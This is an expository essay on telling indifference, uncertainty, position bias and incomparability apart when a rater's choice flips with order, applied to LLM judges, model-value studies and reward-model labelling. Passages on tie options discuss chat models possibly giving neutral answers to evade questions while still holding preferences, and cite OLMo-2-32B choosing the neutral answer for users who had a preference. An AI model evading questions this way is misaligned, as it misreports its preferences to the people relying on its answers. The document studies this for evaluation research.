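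"Unranked" describes what an observer can conclude. The rater may have a ranking that the slot hides, as this judge does, or may have no ranking at all. Two options are incomparable for someone who considers neither better but doesn't consider them equally good either. For example, one proof might be short but hard to follow and another long but clear, and a mathematician might have no settled way to trade brevity against clarity. The mathematician will still name one if forced to choose. Danan notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume that the person can compare everything.

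Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecision. Standard theory assumes the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who is willing to take z when y is available must also be willing to take z from any other set containing both, if they are willing to take y from that set. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom that allows indecision.

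Let x be the short proof, y the long one, and z a copy of the short proof with a step missing. The mathematician prefers x to z. If x and y were equally good, y would also be better than z. If x and y are incomparable, the mathematician may be unable to rank y against z. They might then take z when offered only y and z, but when offered all three they might take x or y and would never take z, because x is plainly better. The weak axiom forbids this combination of choices, which is reasonable for an indecisive person but not for an indifferent one. The small-improvement test, described in the next section, relies on the same idea.

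The test doesn't work as well on choices that depend on a frame. The judge in the table chooses x from {x, y} when x comes first, but when it chooses from all three texts, it sometimes chooses y and never x. This breaks the weak axiom in the same way. An observer who ignored the slots would call the judge indecisive, even though it assigns the texts values of 1, 2 and 3.

### A hundred raters and one pair

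In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study a population instead of one person. Their method needs only one answer from each rater, so a rater's first answer cannot affect a second.

Suppose 100 raters see x first and 70 of them choose it, while another 100 see x second and 40 of them choose it. Ignore sampling error, so that the two groups stand for the same population. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

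1. Every rater strictly prefers x or y, and the order doesn't change which.
2. Which order a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose, as when chance assigns it.
3. A rater who would choose the same option in both orders prefers that option.
4. The order pushes everyone the same way. Here, nobody would choose x only when it comes second.

By the fourth assumption, the 40 raters in 100 who choose x when it comes second would also choose it when it comes first, so they always choose x. Likewise, the 30 who choose y even when x comes first always choose y. The remaining 30 flip. Among the 70 consistent raters, 40 (57 percent) prefer x. If P1 and P2 are now the shares of raters who choose x when it comes first and second, the share of consistent raters who prefer x is P2 / (P2 + 1 − P1).

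The answers put no limit on what the 30 who flip prefer. The share of all raters who prefer x is therefore 40 percent if none of the 30 do and 70 percent if all of them do. Anything more exact depends on an assumption about those 30:

| Assumption about the 30 who flip | Share of all raters who prefer x |
|---|---|
| None prefer x | 40% |
| Half prefer x, as order averaging implies | 55% |
| They prefer x as often as the consistent raters do | 57% |
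| All prefer x | 70% |

Goldin and Reck note that averaging choices over frames brings an option's share closer to one half than it is among people whose choice doesn't change with the frame. For this reason, a referendum that needed a supermajority could fail if officials assigned two wordings at random.

Their result is much weaker if the order pushes some raters one way and some the other. The same figures could come from 10 raters who always choose x, 60 who always take the first slot and 30 who always take the second. Since 90 of the 100 would flip, the share who prefer x could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. At least 57 percent of the consistent raters would still prefer x. In the experiment with striped patches, the order did shift two observers' answers in opposite directions.

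Noise is another problem, because the method treats each rater's answer in each order as fixed. Under the model with two quantities, 100 identical raters with a value gap of 0.22 and a pull of 0.63 would also choose x 70 percent of the time when it came first and 40 percent when it came second. Every one of them prefers x, so the true share is 100 percent, well outside the range of 40 to 70 percent. Noise breaks two of the assumptions here, because a rater would choose x only when it came second in 12 percent of swaps, and would choose y both times despite preferring x in 18 percent. Using the method on noisy raters would require first asking each of them several times in each order.

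### What to assume about those who flip

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large firm that changed its pension plan in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up to take part, and 49.1 percent did. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9 percent took part. If the default pushed everyone in the same direction, 63.2 percent of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 77.7 percent of that group preferred to enrol.

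For all employees, the four assumptions give a range of 49.1 to 85.9 percent. Goldin and Reck then tried several ways of narrowing it:

- If the employees whose choice depended on the default had the same preferences as the others, the figure is 77.7 percent.
- If that holds only among employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, it is 75.0 percent.
- If employees followed the default when they had too little at stake to bother choosing, it is 69.2 percent.

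The first of these is doubtful, because in groups where more employees were consistent, more also preferred to enrol. All three put the majority on the same side, so the choice between them affects only its size. That agreement was partly luck. In the example with 100 raters, the range runs from 40 to 70 percent, so the choice could change which side has the majority.

More evidence can shrink the range. Goldin and Reck suggest finding something, such as time pressure, that changes how many people follow the frame but not what they prefer. Suppose that with more time, 60 raters in 100 choose x when it comes first and 42 when it comes second. Then 42 always choose x, 40 always choose y and 18 flip. Of the twelve raters who stopped flipping, two prefer x and ten prefer y. The share of all raters who prefer x must now lie between 42 and 60 percent, and the 57 percent figure looks like a poor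 guess for those who flip. The calculation fails if the extra time changes anyone's preference, as it may well do when raters are judging something like a proof, where more time could reveal a mistake.

Goldin and Reck mention the philosophical position that people who choose inconsistently have no preference that should count. On that view, 57 percent is the final answer and there is nothing to find out about the other 30 raters.

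### What the caution costs

Treating every flipped pair as unranked can leave an observer with few rankings. In the experiment with news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders on 795 of 1,000 pairs, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank at most 205 of them from its verdicts. Ferreira makes a similar point in *Which choices merit deference* about a woman choosing between snacks. If only choices that stay the same across contexts count, an observer can't say which snack is better for her.

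Critics mainly object that the rule ignores useful information. It treats a judge that leans barely toward x in one order and strongly toward y in the other the same as a judge that leans equally in both directions. An observer with a theory of how the frame affects choices could infer more about the preference. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) take this approach in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. They assume that some mental process distorts a person's underlying preferences, and work backwards from the choices to the preferences. They show how to do this for two processes, choosing the first acceptable option and making small errors of assessment. The model with a value gap and a position pull applies the same approach to judges.

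The defenders reply that such a theory needs evidence of its own. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later account of Bernheim and Rangel's approach, describes the approach's advantage as avoiding "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about a person's objectives. Goldin and Reck add that conclusions often depend on which theory the researcher picks, and that people's choices may not show which one is right.

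The model with two quantities shows how this can happen. It assumes that the first slot helps x and y equally. For a rater who chooses x 70 percent of the time when x comes first and 40 percent when x comes second, it gives a value gap of 0.22 in favour of x. But if the first slot adds 1.05 to x and only 0.2 to y, a gap of 0.2 in favour of y produces the same percentages. Asking about more pairs would not help. If the slot can help each text by a different amount, every text has one score for the first slot and another for the second, and the choices can't show which is the true one. Equal help is also not a safe assumption, since Yin and colleagues suggest that coming first helps good options and hurts poor ones.

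How much this matters depends on the pair. For the rater above, the preference reverses if the first slot is worth more than about 0.85 to x and less than about 0.41 to y, which is a modest difference. The difference would have to be much larger for GPT-4o-mini to prefer receiving $30 to saving a life. If the critic's figures are right, the second slot would have to be worth more than 11.5 to the life and less than 0.75 to the $30. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave both pairs unranked, but that much caution is warranted only for the first.

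## Tests that tell the readings apart

Asking a question once in each order gives two answers, and raters who are indifferent, unsure, biased or unable to compare the options could all give the same pair of answers. Three tests can help tell these cases apart: repeating the question in each order, offering a tie, and making one option slightly better.

### Asking again in each order

Ask about the pair many times with x first and many times with x second. The two shares estimate P1 and P2, which give the value gap and the position pull in units of choice noise. The readings predict different results:

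- **Indifference:** over both orders together, the answers split evenly, however strong the pull.
- **Uncertainty, in the sense of noise:** the gap is small, and the answers vary even while the order stays the same.
- **Position bias:** one option leads over both orders together, but the pull is larger than the gap.
- **No preference independent of the question:** the formulas still return a gap, but new wording or new labels could reverse it.

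Yin and colleagues used this test to find preferences between colours that the slot had hidden at temperature 0.

The test needs more answers than researchers usually collect. With n answers in each order, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly

(1 / 4n) × [ 1 / (P1(1 − P1)) + 1 / (P2(1 − P2)) ].

A probability close to 0 or 1 makes its term in the standard error large, so a strong pull makes the gap hard to measure. For the biased rater in the first section, with a gap of 1 and a pull of 3, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 66 answers in each order. Reaching that threshold with a gap of 0.2 takes about 200 answers in each order if there is no pull, and about 1,130 if the pull is 3.

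Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers in each order, which is often too few to estimate the gap at all. The biased rater has an 83 percent chance of choosing x all ten times it is listed first, and the log-odds of a unanimous result are infinite.

If a model exposes its probabilities, one prompt in each order gives both log-odds with no sampling error. This works less well for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning, which varies from run to run. Changing the temperature doesn't matter, because it leaves the ratio of pull to gap unchanged.

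A pair of identical options makes a good control. Neither option is better, so any preference between them must come from position or label. *Choices from Identical Options* reports that when a supermarket stocked four rows of the same product, 71 percent of purchases came from the middle two. A judge could be asked to compare an answer with an exact copy of itself, and the split in its choices would show how strongly position or label affects it on material of that kind. The result wouldn't carry over to every other pair, because the effect can change with the quality of the options, and a judge that notices the copy may not treat the task as an ordinary comparison.

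### Why people are harder to ask twice

A person who recognises a pair can repeat the earlier choice without judging the options again, which makes people look more consistent than they are. This doesn't happen with a model that gets each question in a separate prompt.

Choosing may also change what a person prefers. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. The rating of the chosen painting tends to go up and that of the rejected one down. But as Johansson (2013) points out, this design can't show whether the choice changed the preference or the pattern is a statistical artefact. The choice may reveal which painting the person already liked slightly better.

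Human raters also get tired, so *Biscuits Enriched with Monofloral Bee Pollens*, a study with 100 tasters, split the tasting over two sessions. Most people can't give several hundred answers about one pair, so studies of people have to pool raters or pairs and make the assumptions that pooling requires.

*Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares two ways to use a few repetitions in blind product tests. One is to ask for four paired choices. The other is to ask for one paired choice and two triangle comparisons, in which two of three samples are the same and the taster has to find the odd one out. The triangle comparisons show whether the taster can tell the products apart. A taster who can't is choosing by chance, and counting those choices as preferences biases the result.

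When a judge's choice between two proofs flips with their order, a researcher could also ask it how the proofs differ, such as which one skips a case. If it can't find the difference, the flip is weak evidence about what it values.

### Steady answers and missing knowledge

Agreement across repeated samples doesn't show that a model's answer is correct. A model comparing two proofs can choose the flawed one in 99 of 100 samples because it misses the same error every time.

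When people answer the same question repeatedly, their answers vary partly because they look again and notice something new. A model has the same prompt and the same learned knowledge each time, so repeated sampling draws from one set of probabilities. A thousand answers give a precise estimate of those probabilities but add no evidence about the options. Sampled reasoning is a partial exception, because the model may catch an error in one run that it misses in another.

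To test for a lack of knowledge, an experimenter has to change what the rater knows. Labruna and colleagues did this by removing the passage that contained the answer. If extra evidence stops the choice from changing with the order, uncertainty was at least part of the cause. If the rater understands the evidence and the choice still changes with the order, indifference or position bias becomes more likely.

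### Offering a tie

A forced choice gives an indifferent rater no way to say so. If ties are allowed, a rater who picked a letter only because the prompt required one should answer "tie" in both orders. A biased rater should still switch options when the order changes, because the position makes one option look better. The test also needs separate answers for the other two readings. An unsure rater would want "can't tell", and a rater who finds the options incomparable might choose "it depends" but shouldn't choose "tie".

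Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied this test to one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues took the same 11 countries and asked GPT-4o about every pair in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. They used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale without that option.

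GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, so all 11 countries got the same score. On the four-point scale, it produced a ranking again. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers largely result from how the researcher asks.

The neutral answers show that GPT-4o doesn't express the ranking when it can decline to choose, but they don't show that the gaps between countries are exactly zero. A rater can reasonably say "no preference" whenever the difference is too small to matter, so a tie means only that the gap is below the rater's threshold. A rater with tiny gaps would call every pair a tie but still produce a ranking when forced to choose. If the slot helped every country equally, an exactly indifferent rater would produce a ranking only by chance.

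A more common objection is that GPT-4o was trained to evade the question by giving the neutral answer. Developers train chat models to be even-handed on sensitive subjects, and most of them would want the answer "all lives are equal". GPT-4o could have learned to give that answer without treating lives equally in its other choices. In that case, the forced choices would be better evidence of what it does when no neutral answer is available.

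As a check, researchers can offer a tie option on pairs where the model should have a clear preference, such as saving ten lives or saving one. A model that declares a tie on those pairs too is using the neutral answer to avoid the subject.

### Neutral answers from 24 models

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, provide some evidence about whether neutral answers hide real preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more in the abstract, and revealed preferences by giving the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values. They ran each test both with a forced choice and with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as additional options.

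When the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values by the rest, and compared that ranking with the one from forced choices in the dilemmas. The two rankings matched better than when the models had to choose on the abstract questions too. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

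The match improved when the neutral answers were dropped, which suggests that many of them marked comparisons where the model had only a weak preference or none, and where a forced answer would have added noise. If they had mostly concealed firm preferences, dropping them should have made the match worse. The match also tended to be better in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 16 models that had a capability score. This pattern did not appear when both sets of answers were forced.

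When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Versions of Mistral-3-8B answered neutrally in nearly all the dilemmas, which left almost nothing to rank. The models may have few preferences between values in realistic situations, or they may avoid hard questions whenever the prompt lets them. The correlation can't distinguish these explanations, because both would leave few decisive answers.

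The models also gave different kinds of neutral answers. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 percent of the time, whereas Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends" to the abstract questions. At least part of this difference seems likely to come from how the models learned to decline, so the answers may not show that Gemma is indifferent or that Qwen's preferences depend on the circumstances. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy when no details are given.

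An informative test would check, for each pair, whether a model answers "equal" when allowed to and whether its choice flips with the order when it must pick one option. If indifference causes the flips, they should occur mostly on pairs the model sometimes calls equal and rarely on the others. A flip on a pair the model never calls equal is better evidence of position bias.

### Identical crisps

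Food researchers have tested the tie option by giving people two samples of the same product (a "placebo pair") and asking which is better, with "no preference" as an allowed answer. If people used that answer whenever they had no preference, nearly everyone would choose it.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran placebo tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were identical potato crisps and the answer sheet had one "no preference" option, only about 30 percent chose it. Placing that option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference. Offering two or three ways to report no preference raised the figure to as much as 60 percent. Korean consumers reported no preference less often than Americans did.

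*Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found the same with crisps, orange juice and cookies. Most tasters reported a preference between identical samples. Asking them to rate how much they liked each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences, and a six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of categories. Two ratings are more likely to coincide on a coarse scale, so a judge that scores answers out of five will produce more ties than one that scores them out of a hundred, even if both detect the same differences.

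Some of these preferences may be real, since two crisps from one bag can differ in salt or thickness. This is why the researchers call the samples "putatively" identical. But such differences probably explain only a small part of the result. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014) note that researchers sometimes keep only the tasters who pass a placebo test, which usually leaves 20 to 35 percent of the sample. With unusual instructions and questions that removed the pressure to name a favourite, they could keep 80 to 90 percent. The crisps hadn't become more alike, so most of the extra preferences must have come from the way the researchers asked.

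A "no preference" answer doesn't always mean indifference. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers taste two kinds of crisps and two fruit drinks in three tests. Under 30 percent chose "no preference" in any of the tests. Those who did included people who could tell the samples apart but didn't care about the difference, and people who couldn't tell them apart.

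The usual remedy is to compare the answers about two different products with a baseline of answers about identical samples from the same product category, an approach Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. Suppose that identical crisps produce a split of 35 percent for one sample, 30 percent for no preference and 35 percent for the other. If two different recipes produce the same split, there is no sign that anyone can taste a difference they care about. If the split is 45, 10 and 45, neither recipe is ahead, but far fewer people have no preference than with identical crisps. The tasters probably form two groups with opposite preferences. A forced choice would have produced an even split in both cases.

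Most people name a favourite between identical samples, while some models answer neutrally almost every time. People may therefore declare ties too rarely, and chat models too often. A rate of ties is weak evidence of indifference without a baseline for the same rater and wording.

### Users who are indifferent by design

When a real rater reports no preference, nobody can be sure the report is true. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, avoided this problem by asking models to choose for invented people. A prompt might describe a user who likes taking risks and has no consistent preference between vivid and muted colours. The model then chooses either a vivid tangerine or a muted pewter phone case for that user. The prompt stipulates the user's indifference, so the user has no hidden preference between the colours.

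Ren and colleagues kept the colour question the same and changed the user's attitude to risk. A user who doesn't care about colour should get the same mix of tangerine and pewter whether or not they like risk. The mix needn't be even, because someone who doesn't care can always take the same colour.

Ren and colleagues tested five open-weight models and counted a scenario as sensitive if the choice probabilities moved by more than 15 percentage points. They measured the shift separately for each order and labelling of the options before averaging, so opposite shifts couldn't cancel. When the prompt said the user was neutral, between 37.7 and 76.3 percent of 477 scenarios were sensitive, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference about the unrelated matter, no more than 3.6 percent were.

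The models usually reported correctly that the user was indifferent. On a further set of questions, in 515 of 800 cases, a model did so at least 90 percent of the time and still changed its choices by more than 15 points.

These results weaken the suspicion that a model is being evasive when it answers "no preference" and then consistently chooses one option. Here the neutral answer was true, and the forced choices followed an association between risk-taking and bright colours. GPT-4o's ranking of countries could have a similar origin. The ranking would still matter in practice, because a system that has to choose between people would act on the association even if it describes them as equal in worth.

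An experiment by Ren and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that indifferent models fall back on a fixed letter. They told two models to take the first option as a tie-breaker, but 30 to 90 percent of the questions were still sensitive to the user's attitude to risk. If a model doesn't reliably follow that rule when a prompt states it, it is less likely to have adopted the rule by itself. However, the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might follow it more reliably.

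Adding an indifference option to the questions didn't reliably help. It either left the unwanted shift high or, in OLMo-2-32B, cut the model's response to the user's real preferences to 13–29 percent of its normal size. This drop probably occurred because the model began choosing the neutral answer for users who had a preference, which is the evasion that critics of the tie test worry about.

### Improving one option slightly

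Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are equally good without relying on anyone saying so. Suppose someone has to choose between a bicycle and $400 and doesn't prefer either.

1. A sum of $405 is better than $400.
2. If the bicycle and $400 were equally good, $405 would be better than the bicycle.
3. But the person still doesn't prefer $405 to the bicycle.
4. So the bicycle and $400 were not equally good.

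If a person has no preference between a bicycle and another option, and still has none after $5 is added to one of them, many philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable. The argument rules out exact indifference, provided that the person notices the $5 and cares about it. It doesn't rule out uncertainty, because a person who has no idea what the bicycle is worth still won't know after the $5 is added.

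Applied to flips, the argument can distinguish a rater that uses position only to break ties from one that finds an option better because of its position. If a rater picks the first option only when the two are exactly equal, any small difference in value should decide the choice, so $405 should beat the bicycle in both orders. If position makes an option look better, an extra $5 may not be enough to overcome the effect, and the flips will continue until the sum is large enough. GPT-4o's flip between a car and $3,000 is a single data point in such a test.

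The range of prices over which the flips continue measures the pull in money. Let V be the value of the bicycle in dollars and m the sum on offer, and let s be the number of dollars that equals one unit of choice noise. The value gap in favour of the cash is then (m − V) / s. With a pull of b toward the first slot, the chance of taking the cash is

σ((m − V)/s + b) when the cash comes first,

σ((m − V)/s − b) when the bicycle comes first.

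Each chance passes one half when the expression inside the brackets is zero, which happens at a price of V − bs when the cash comes first and V + bs when the bicycle comes first. The midpoint between the two prices is V, the value of the bicycle. Half the distance between them is bs, the dollar value of the favoured slot.

For example, suppose a rater starts choosing the cash more than half the time at $350 when the cash comes first, but only at $450 when the bicycle comes first. If value rises linearly with money, the bicycle is worth $400 and coming first adds $50. If value rises with the logarithm of money, the bicycle is worth the geometric mean of the two amounts, about $397, and coming first is equivalent to multiplying a sum by about 1.13.

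Varying the price also measures the size of the unit of noise, which repetition alone can't do. A rater with s = $25 and b = 2 has the same two switching points as a rater with s = $100 and b = 0.5, so the slot is worth $50 to both. The second switches more gradually because its noise is larger. At $400, the first rater's choice flips on 79 percent of swaps and the second's on 53 percent.

"Breaking indifference at once" needs a careful definition, because a noisy rater with no pull will still flip fairly often at $405. But its two switching points are the same, so there is no band between them, and it takes the cash slightly more than half the time across both orders as soon as the price passes V.

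### What else could make a band

A band from $350 to $450 doesn't prove that being listed first adds $50 to an option's value, because a rater for whom position adds nothing can produce the same band. Suppose this second rater thinks the bicycle is clearly better than $350 and clearly worse than $450, can't compare it with sums in between, and takes the first option when stuck. The rater will then take any sum above $350 when the cash comes first, but only sums from $450 upward when the bicycle does. Collecting more answers at more prices won't separate the two raters.

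A third rater could believe that the bicycle has a definite value, know only that it lies between $350 and $450, and take the first option when unsure. The band would again be the same.

If coming first is worth $50 in every choice, the rater should also flip between $370 and $400 in cash, while a rater who only has trouble comparing bicycles with money will take the $400 in either order. A reliable price guide helps to identify the unsure rater, because it should shrink that rater's band. It might move the biased rater's band to a new midpoint without narrowing it, and it won't help someone who has difficulty weighing exercise against savings.

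Comparing two sums of cash is a limited test because the pull may depend on the material. A judge could have a strong pull when it compares essays and almost none when it compares numbers. If the band disappears for cash, that is evidence against a constant pull, but not against one that acts mainly on hard comparisons.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the largest test of this kind on language models in *Incoherent Values*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing the quality of one feature at a time. Each outcome and its versions form a seven-step ladder, with the original in the middle. GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed all the checks.

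Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements. They asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and statement. If a model's preferences are coherent, the win rate should never fall as the outcome gets better. They call such a curve strictly monotone. A model fails this test if it prefers step 4 to some statement but prefers that statement to step 5.

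The table shows the six models tested with reasoning both off and on. "Never falls" is the share of curves that are strictly monotone, and "rising trend" is the share with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Rising trend, off | Rising trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
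| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes preferences more coherent and has a larger effect than model size. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning scored higher than the much larger GPT-5.4 without it. GLM-4.5-Hybrid was an exception, as its score fell with reasoning.

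The last two columns suggest that reasoning may have made some models more consistent partly by making them less responsive to the improvements. A model that chooses the same side at every step passes, because a completely flat curve never falls. In all six models, fewer curves had a significant trend with reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest share of curves that never fall and the lowest share with a significant trend, and Ajayi and colleagues remark on how flat its curves are. The trend test overstates the evidence, because it counts ten answers to one prompt separately even though answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical.

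A constant position pull can't produce the falling curves. Averaging over both orders gives a win rate of half of σ(d + b) + σ(d − b), which rises with d for any b, so a better outcome should always do at least as well. A fall requires something else, such as leftover randomness, a pull that changes from one step to the next, steps that the model can't tell apart, or preferences that really reverse. Ajayi and colleagues also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. A pair decided entirely by position would have a win rate of one half, so position probably didn't decide most of these comparisons.

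Ajayi and colleagues also asked the models to choose between steps on the same ladder, once in each order, which is like comparing two sums of cash. GPT-5.4 with reasoning picked the better step 99.4 percent of the time. Since a flip makes one of the two answers wrong, it flipped on at most about 1.2 percent of those pairs. But when it compared the same steps with unrelated outcomes, more than 40 percent of its curves fell somewhere. The model could tell which step was better but did not apply that difference consistently in other comparisons. This fits difficulty in comparing unlike things better than it fits a constant pull.

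Some of the falls may come from the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring steps could be too similar for a model to distinguish. Each improvement has to be large enough for the rater to notice but too small to decide the choice by itself, and written outcomes are much harder to adjust than prices. Results also varied widely by subject. Without reasoning, 68 percent of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 38 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues link the low scores on personal freedom and religion to real disagreement in the training data. That would fit incomparability, but personal freedom had only three ladders and religion only one.

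Their design could measure a band directly if it kept the answers for the two orders separate. For each ladder and statement, the band would be the number of steps between the point where the model switches when the ladder outcome comes first and the point where it switches when the statement comes first. Because the steps have no common unit, this would show whether a band exists but not what the slot is worth. Measuring the slot's worth would still require something with a price.

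### What each test should show

The table applies to a single pair of options for which a forced choice changes when their order is reversed. "Incomparable" means that there is no ranking of the two options to find.

| Reading | Ask many times in each order | Offer neutral answers | Improve x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Even split over both orders | "Equal" in both orders | x moves ahead at once |
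| Unsure | Varied answers if noisy; otherwise can look indifferent | "Can't tell" | Band may remain; information narrows it |
| Biased by position | One option leads, but the pull exceeds the gap | Flips continue | Band remains; half its width is the slot's value |
| Incomparable | No fixed pattern | "Depends", or neither option | Band remains, but not between like options |
| Where the test fails | Costly; impractical with people; doesn't measure knowledge | People avoid ties; models may use them to evade | Pull, doubt and incomparability can give the same band |

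## What label each reading gives a reward model

A developer who has some idea why a judge flips on a pair still has to decide how to label it in the training data. The developer can record a win for one option, a tie, or a probability split between the two options, or can leave the pair out. Neither a tie nor a missing label indicates a winner, but only the tie changes the reward model's scores.

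### How a label moves two scores

The loss from the first section, −log σ(r(x) − r(y)), covers only a clear win for x. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend it to a soft label q, a number between 0 and 1 that states the probability that x is better than y. Write Δ for r(x) − r(y), the gap that the reward model currently predicts. The loss is then

L = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ).

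A win for x is q = 1, a win for y is q = 0, and a tie is q = ½. To see what a label does, increase Δ slightly. The term log σ(Δ) rises at the rate 1 − σ(Δ), and log σ(−Δ) falls at the rate σ(Δ), so the slope of the loss is

−q(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − q)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − q.

Training moves Δ against this slope. Δ rises while the predicted probability is below the label, falls while it is above, and stops changing when the two are equal.

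Suppose the reward model scores x two points above y, which gives x an 88 percent chance of winning. A label recording a win for x has a slope of −0.12 and pushes the scores slightly further apart. A tie has a slope of +0.38, so it pushes them together about three times as strongly. Recording a tie assumes that the two answers deserve equal scores, and if they don't, training on it shrinks a real difference. A missing label contributes no slope, but the reward model will still score both answers from what it learned on other pairs.

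A label can also carry a weight w, which multiplies its slope, so a weight of zero is the same as no label. If several labels apply to the same pair, the slopes cancel where σ(Δ) equals the weighted average of the labels. For example, suppose a careful rater gives 0.95 and a careless one calls the pair a tie (0.5). With equal weights, the probability settles at 0.725, a gap of about 1. If the tie's weight is reduced to 0.2 of the other label's, it settles at 0.875, a gap of about 1.9.

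Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same loss, but an answer's score depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tie then means the ratio between the two answers' probabilities should keep its starting value, even if one answer is more likely than the other.

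### Labels for the four readings

If the rater is indifferent, the right label is a tie at full weight. For example, two answers might differ only in whether they use "film" or "movie". A reward model may have accidentally learned to score one word higher, and training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. Discarding such pairs removes the data needed to correct this.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects that labels near one half cause "unnecessary model updates" in DPO. Its alternative multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2q − 1, so a tie has no effect and a label of 0.55 has little. With the ordinary loss, a label of 0.55 stops widening the gap at 0.2. With the alternative, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so 0.55 becomes a weak preference for x rather than an estimate of how much better x is. Whether a tie's update is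 unnecessary depends on why the label is one half. If the rater found the answers equal, the update is the reason for including the pair, but if the rater had no idea, it would be better to leave the scores alone.

The label for an uncertain rater depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the rater has a small value gap and a lot of choice noise, repeated answers estimate a probability such as 0.55, which is the correct label. If the rater lacks knowledge, a probability can be misleading. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance that proof x is sound and proof y is flawed, and a 40 percent chance of the reverse. Training on a label of 0.6 gives the reward model a gap of 0.4, as if the proofs were nearly equal in quality, although one is much better.

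The label does less damage on average than this suggests, because the slope is linear in q. If proof x is sound in 60 percent of such cases, the rater's labels push the scores by the same average amount as the true answers would. But an expert would have labelled some of those pairs 1 and others 0, and a reward model could have learned to recognise the flaw from that pattern, which a constant 0.6 lacks. Giving the label a lower weight keeps it from overriding better-informed labels, but only more evidence or another rater can supply the missing information.

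If position bias caused the flip, the label should depend only on the value gap. For the biased rater from the first section, with a gap of 1 and a pull of 3, the label is σ(1), or 0.73. A developer can either estimate the log-odds in each order and average them, or include the pull, b, in the loss. The second method replaces d with Δ in the first section's formulas for P1 and P2. Training then estimates b for each judge along with the scores, and the developer discards b afterwards.

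Cai and colleagues show that this method can work even if nobody sees the same pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three pairs and sees x before y, y before z, and z before x. If x, y and z also stand for the options' scores, and b is the pull toward the first option, the log-odds of choosing the first option are x − y + b, y − z + b and z − x + b. The scores cancel in the sum, leaving 3b. The method fails if an answer's source determines its position. For example, a developer who always shows the new model's answer before the old model's can't separate the pull from the new model's quality.

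The correction removes only the effect of position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that comparisons between finished answers can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's bias toward elaborate writing. If you add a point to the quality score of every elaborate answer and subtract a point from the estimated bias, every predicted choice stays the same. Position bias can be measured because the same pair can be shown in both orders. In tests on answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate one every time, so a label corrected for its position bias would still favour elaboration.

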